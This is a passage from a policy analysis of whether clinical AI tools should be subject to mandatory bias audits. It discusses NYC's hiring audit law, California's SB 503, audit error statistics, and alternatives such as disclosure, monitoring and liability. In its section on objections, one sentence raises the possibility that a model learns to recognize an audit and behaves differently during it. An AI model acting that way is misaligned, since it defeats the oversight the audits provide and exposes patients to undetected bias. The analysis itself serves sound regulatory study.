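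5. The gain to patients exceeds the cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Studies have shown that models differ in bias in emergency triage, but not in pain treatment. General claims are unreliable because patterns can vary within a single study. In the eating-disorder study by McCalla and colleagues, race affected all ten models in the same direction, but sex did not. Most of the political dispute is about whether audits work, whether anyone acts on them and whether they are worth the money.

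Civil rights groups are among the strongest supporters of audits. In December 2025, the NAACP called for bias audits and "equity-first" standards in medical AI, according to Reuters' *NAACP pressing for 'equity-first' AI standards in medicine* (2025). In a later policy paper, the NAACP (2026) also asked for public data, a central system for reporting incidents, and trials of new tools in rural clinics and tribal communities.

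*AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled* (Southwick, 2026) quotes Avishkar Sharma, director of AI at Jefferson Health, who compares a biased tool to a contaminated batch of anesthetic that a hospital would pull immediately. But Sharma tells hospitals not to wait for a federal mandate, so he is arguing for audits and not necessarily for a law. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, says that large health care providers in particular lack good structures for overseeing AI. If he is right, voluntary audits will probably leave gaps.

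### How much variation makes an audit worthwhile

Suppose the average model recommends a treatment two percentage points less often for one group of patients, and a regulator considers any gap above five points unacceptable. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of unacceptable models depends on the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the models are spread around the average:

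share unacceptable = P[Z > (5 − 2) / SD]

Here Z is a standard normal variable. About 0.1% of models (one in 740) exceed the limit if the SD is 1 point, and about 16% (one in six) do if it is 3 points. The claim "language models have a two-point bias" is equally true in both cases, but a hospital that picked a model at random would be far more likely to get an unacceptable one in the second.

Suppose an audit catches 80% of unacceptable models and wrongly fails 5% of acceptable ones. The table shows the expected results for 100 models.

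| | SD of 1 point | SD of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable models | 0.13 | 15.9 |
| Unacceptable models that fail (true alarms) | 0.11 | 12.7 |
| Unacceptable models that pass | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| Acceptable models that fail (false alarms) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Share of failures that are true alarms | 2% | 75% |

If models are much alike, the audit produces about 46 false alarms for every true one. Requiring it would then make sense only if approving an unacceptable model did at least 46 times as much harm as rejecting an acceptable one. If models vary more, the requirement can make sense even when rejecting an acceptable model does up to three times as much harm as approving an unacceptable one. Both calculations leave out the cost of the audits.

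An equivalence test would catch more unacceptable models but also fail more acceptable ones. If it caught 95% of unacceptable models and failed 20% of acceptable ones, it would correctly fail 15 models and wrongly fail 17 in the more varied market. The developer of a wrongly failed model could still get it approved by testing it on more cases.

How much the models vary probably depends on the clinical task. In the five-model triage audit, the net shifts against women had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is closer to the more varied case, though five models give only a rough estimate. Pain treatment may be closer to the less varied case.

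### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what an audit mandate does in practice. It covers certain automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex, and the employer must publish a summary:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

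If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students checked 391 employers in late 2023 and found only 18 published audit reports. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If a law on clinical tools used the same definition, a hospital could claim an exemption for any tool whose advice doctors are free to ignore.

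Some employers publish an audit while disputing that the law requires it. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover the firm's tool. The audit also shows that testing before use is feasible. The auditor used 95,715 records of past applications and finished in May 2026, almost four weeks before the earliest date PwC planned to release the tool.

The published audits are often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Some audits relied on invented applicants, and one of these audits used a random number generator to produce the scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool had worked at any one employer.

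In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150 = 27% and their impact ratio 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%. Hospitals would face this problem when testing a tool on real records, but not in a counterfactual audit.

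Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then withheld it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were that low.

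Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its enforcement in general is becoming more aggressive.

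Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the tools. One company told the researchers it had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which could have made its hiring fairer or less fair.

This record counts against the premise that detecting bias changes what people do, at least when the law sets no pass mark and is rarely enforced. Medicine has more encouraging examples. After researchers found racial bias in the risk score that predicted cost, its manufacturer confirmed the finding, and changing what the score predicted removed most of the bias. In that case, the people who learned about the bias could change the algorithm.

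### California's abandoned audit rule

California came close to requiring audits of clinical tools. In July 2025, a legislative committee added an audit rule to Senate Bill 503, a bill on bias in medical AI sponsored by the California Black Health Network. From 2030, developers would have had to submit their systems to an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. Hospitals that only used a tool would have been exempt. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025), many users of AI don't know enough about it to judge whether a developer has met its duties, and the 2030 start date would give a market for auditors time to develop.

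Hospitals accepted the bill except for its audits. California Hospital Association's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) supports a duty to look for bias and reduce it, but objects that the bill didn't make clear whether auditors would examine the developer's procedures or the AI system itself. ATA Action (2025), a telehealth trade association, made the same objection, which was fair because the bill required developers to submit their systems but required auditors to assess whether the developers had met their duties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out a similar gap in New York City's rules, which don't specify whether the auditor should test the hiring tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

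By September 2025, legislators had replaced the audits in California's SB 503 with reports to the state health department, which would not have had to test any system (California Legislature, *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)*, 2025). A year later, the final bill passed the Assembly 70 to 1 and the Senate 39 to 0 (San Bernardino American News, *California's AI Oversight*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

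The new law relies on disclosure and monitoring. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, four days after the federal model cards end. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that developers must tell hospitals what kinds of data trained a tool, how they evaluated it for bias and what risks they know of. The law firm expects hospitals to welcome this, because developers are generally unwilling to provide such information. The votes suggest that disclosure is easier to pass than an audit rule, but they don't show that it protects patients better.

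### Objections to what an audit can detect

Critics commonly raise three objections to the premise that an audit can detect the bias patients will encounter. One is that results go out of date quickly because vendors update their models. ATA Action makes almost the opposite complaint, asking why a developer should pay for an audit every year after a system has passed one. The best answer to both is to tie repeat audits mainly to changes in the deployed configuration, as in the schedule described earlier.

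That answer works only if each audit identifies the exact version of the tool. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. A law would also have to make vendors announce their updates.

Developers could also train a model to pass the test. A regulator should keep the test cases secret and count failed attempts, because a developer that could discard failures could repeat the audit until its model passed. If an unacceptable model has a 20% chance of passing one audit, its chance of passing at least one of three independent audits is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Training to the test does less harm if the cases are realistic and varied, because a model that learns to treat them all equally may also treat real patients more equally. But a model might instead learn to recognize an audit and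 behave differently during it.

The hospital association's other objection was a lack of qualified auditors. It knew of only one company in California that claimed to do this work, and it knew of no accepted standards for auditors' skills or the systems' performance. This was a strong argument against starting immediately. The state has since passed a law on transparency and conflicts of interest among AI auditors, but even an honest auditor needs test cases and an equivalence margin. Without them, a mandate could produce audits as uneven as New York's.

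### The risk of false reassurance

One argument against a requirement is that passing an audit could make matters worse if hospitals then stop looking for bias or clinicians trust the tool too much. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that reported tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and found no published audit in which it had failed one. In hospitals, Schabacker warns that when doctors tend to rely on recommendations, these quickly become "decision-making tools", and experiments have shown that clinicians follow biased advice.

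The best reply is that hospitals already get reassurance from vendors' general claims, which rest on less evidence. A regulator can also require every certificate to state the version, tasks and patient groups tested, the margin, and any group for which there was too little evidence. A purchasing committee can use those details, but a doctor probably won't read them during a consultation, so it would be safer to keep any "certified fair" badge off the screen where the advice appears.

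### Delay and small hospitals

Even if audits work, their burdens may outweigh their benefits. ATA Action warns that having to submit a system to an auditor could keep some developers out of the market, "to the detriment of California patients". The group is partly concerned about intellectual property, but a counterfactual audit doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Delay is a more serious problem, because current care is also unequal. Suppose a hospital's clinicians give women a painkiller 11 percentage points less often than men in the same condition, and a new tool would reduce the gap to six points. If the hospital treats 1,000 women a month, a three-month delay leaves 150 women without a drug they would have received. But a tool that widened the gap to 16 points would do the same amount of harm every three months until someone noticed, whereas the harm from delay stops when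 the audit ends.

This objection is therefore strongest against a long queue for audits or an absolute ban on tools that fail. A hospital could limit the delay by running the audit while it trains staff and tests the tool without showing clinicians its output. Temporary permits for tools that do better than local clinicians would resolve many of the remaining cases.

The California Hospital Association also argues that developers would pass the cost of audits on to small and large hospitals, and so to public insurance programs. Sharing a central test would address most of this objection. The legislative committee intended its rule to cover only the largest developers and offered to amend it if it also covered hospitals serving poor patients. But exempting a small hospital's tools would also remove the protection for its patients, so a subsidy would be better for them. The hardest case is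 a small developer with few customers, because it has nobody to share the cost with.

### Disclosure, monitoring or liability instead

Some opponents would prefer a different rule. They are also disputing that the gain from an audit exceeds its cost, because an audit is worth less if a cheaper rule would protect patients equally well.

Disclosure is the cheapest alternative, and it lets hospitals compare products before they buy. But if the law requires developers to disclose only the audits they have done, they can comply without doing any. *Null Compliance* calls the same incentive among employers "deliberate ignorance". California's law reduces this problem by requiring developers to describe how they evaluated the tool, so a hospital can at least see when testing was limited.

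Monitoring after deployment has the great advantage of measuring what happens to patients. The NAACP wants continuous audits of tools in use. But by the time monitoring detects a bias, it has already affected patients. Suppose clinicians follow a tool that recommends a painkiller for 50% of men and 45% of women with similar injuries. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the hospital needs this many patients of each sex:

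n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

With 100 men and 100 women a week, that takes almost 16 weeks, and by then about 78 women have gone without the drug. For a small ethnic group it could take years.

Monitoring found problems in a recent six-state pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after human review. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The pilot concerned payment and did not test for bias, but it suggests that a monitoring rule should also require publication of the findings.

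Liability would let injured patients sue and let developers and hospitals choose their own precautions. The California Legislature's *AB 2575* would have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the tool. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that in his veto message he objected to the part on retaliation against clinicians and didn't discuss this provision. Even with stronger liability, few patients are likely to sue unless an audit has already exposed the bias, because they can rarely tell that a biased tool affected their care.

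### Four possible rules

The table compares four rules that a legislature could adopt.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every model before use | Large differences in how any tool treats identical patients | Many problems in local records and in clinicians' responses; silent updates |
| Audit only high-risk uses | The same differences in triage, treatment and the rationing of scarce care | Bias in tools wrongly classed as low-risk |
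| Disclose any audit done | Bias that a developer chose to look for and reported honestly | Tools that nobody tested, and results that developers hide |
| Monitor after deployment | Disparities in actual care, including those that follow an update | Harm before detection, and most disparities affecting small groups |

Limiting audits to high-risk uses could save a lot of money and lose little protection. In the earlier example of a market with an SD of 3 points, suppose that 40 of the 100 tools are high-risk and cause 90% of the harm from biased advice. If biased models are equally common among high-risk and other tools, auditing only those 40 would catch about 5 unacceptable models instead of 13, but it would prevent 72% of the harm instead of 80%. It would also cut the number of audits by 60% and false alarms from about 4 to fewer than 2.

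Deciding which uses are high-risk is difficult. Even drafting replies to patients can involve triage, because a reply may tell someone to wait instead of coming in. Doctors may also ask for a diagnosis from a general-purpose assistant that the hospital bought to summarize notes. The law would therefore have to classify a tool by how clinicians use it, and hospitals would have to check whether that use had changed.
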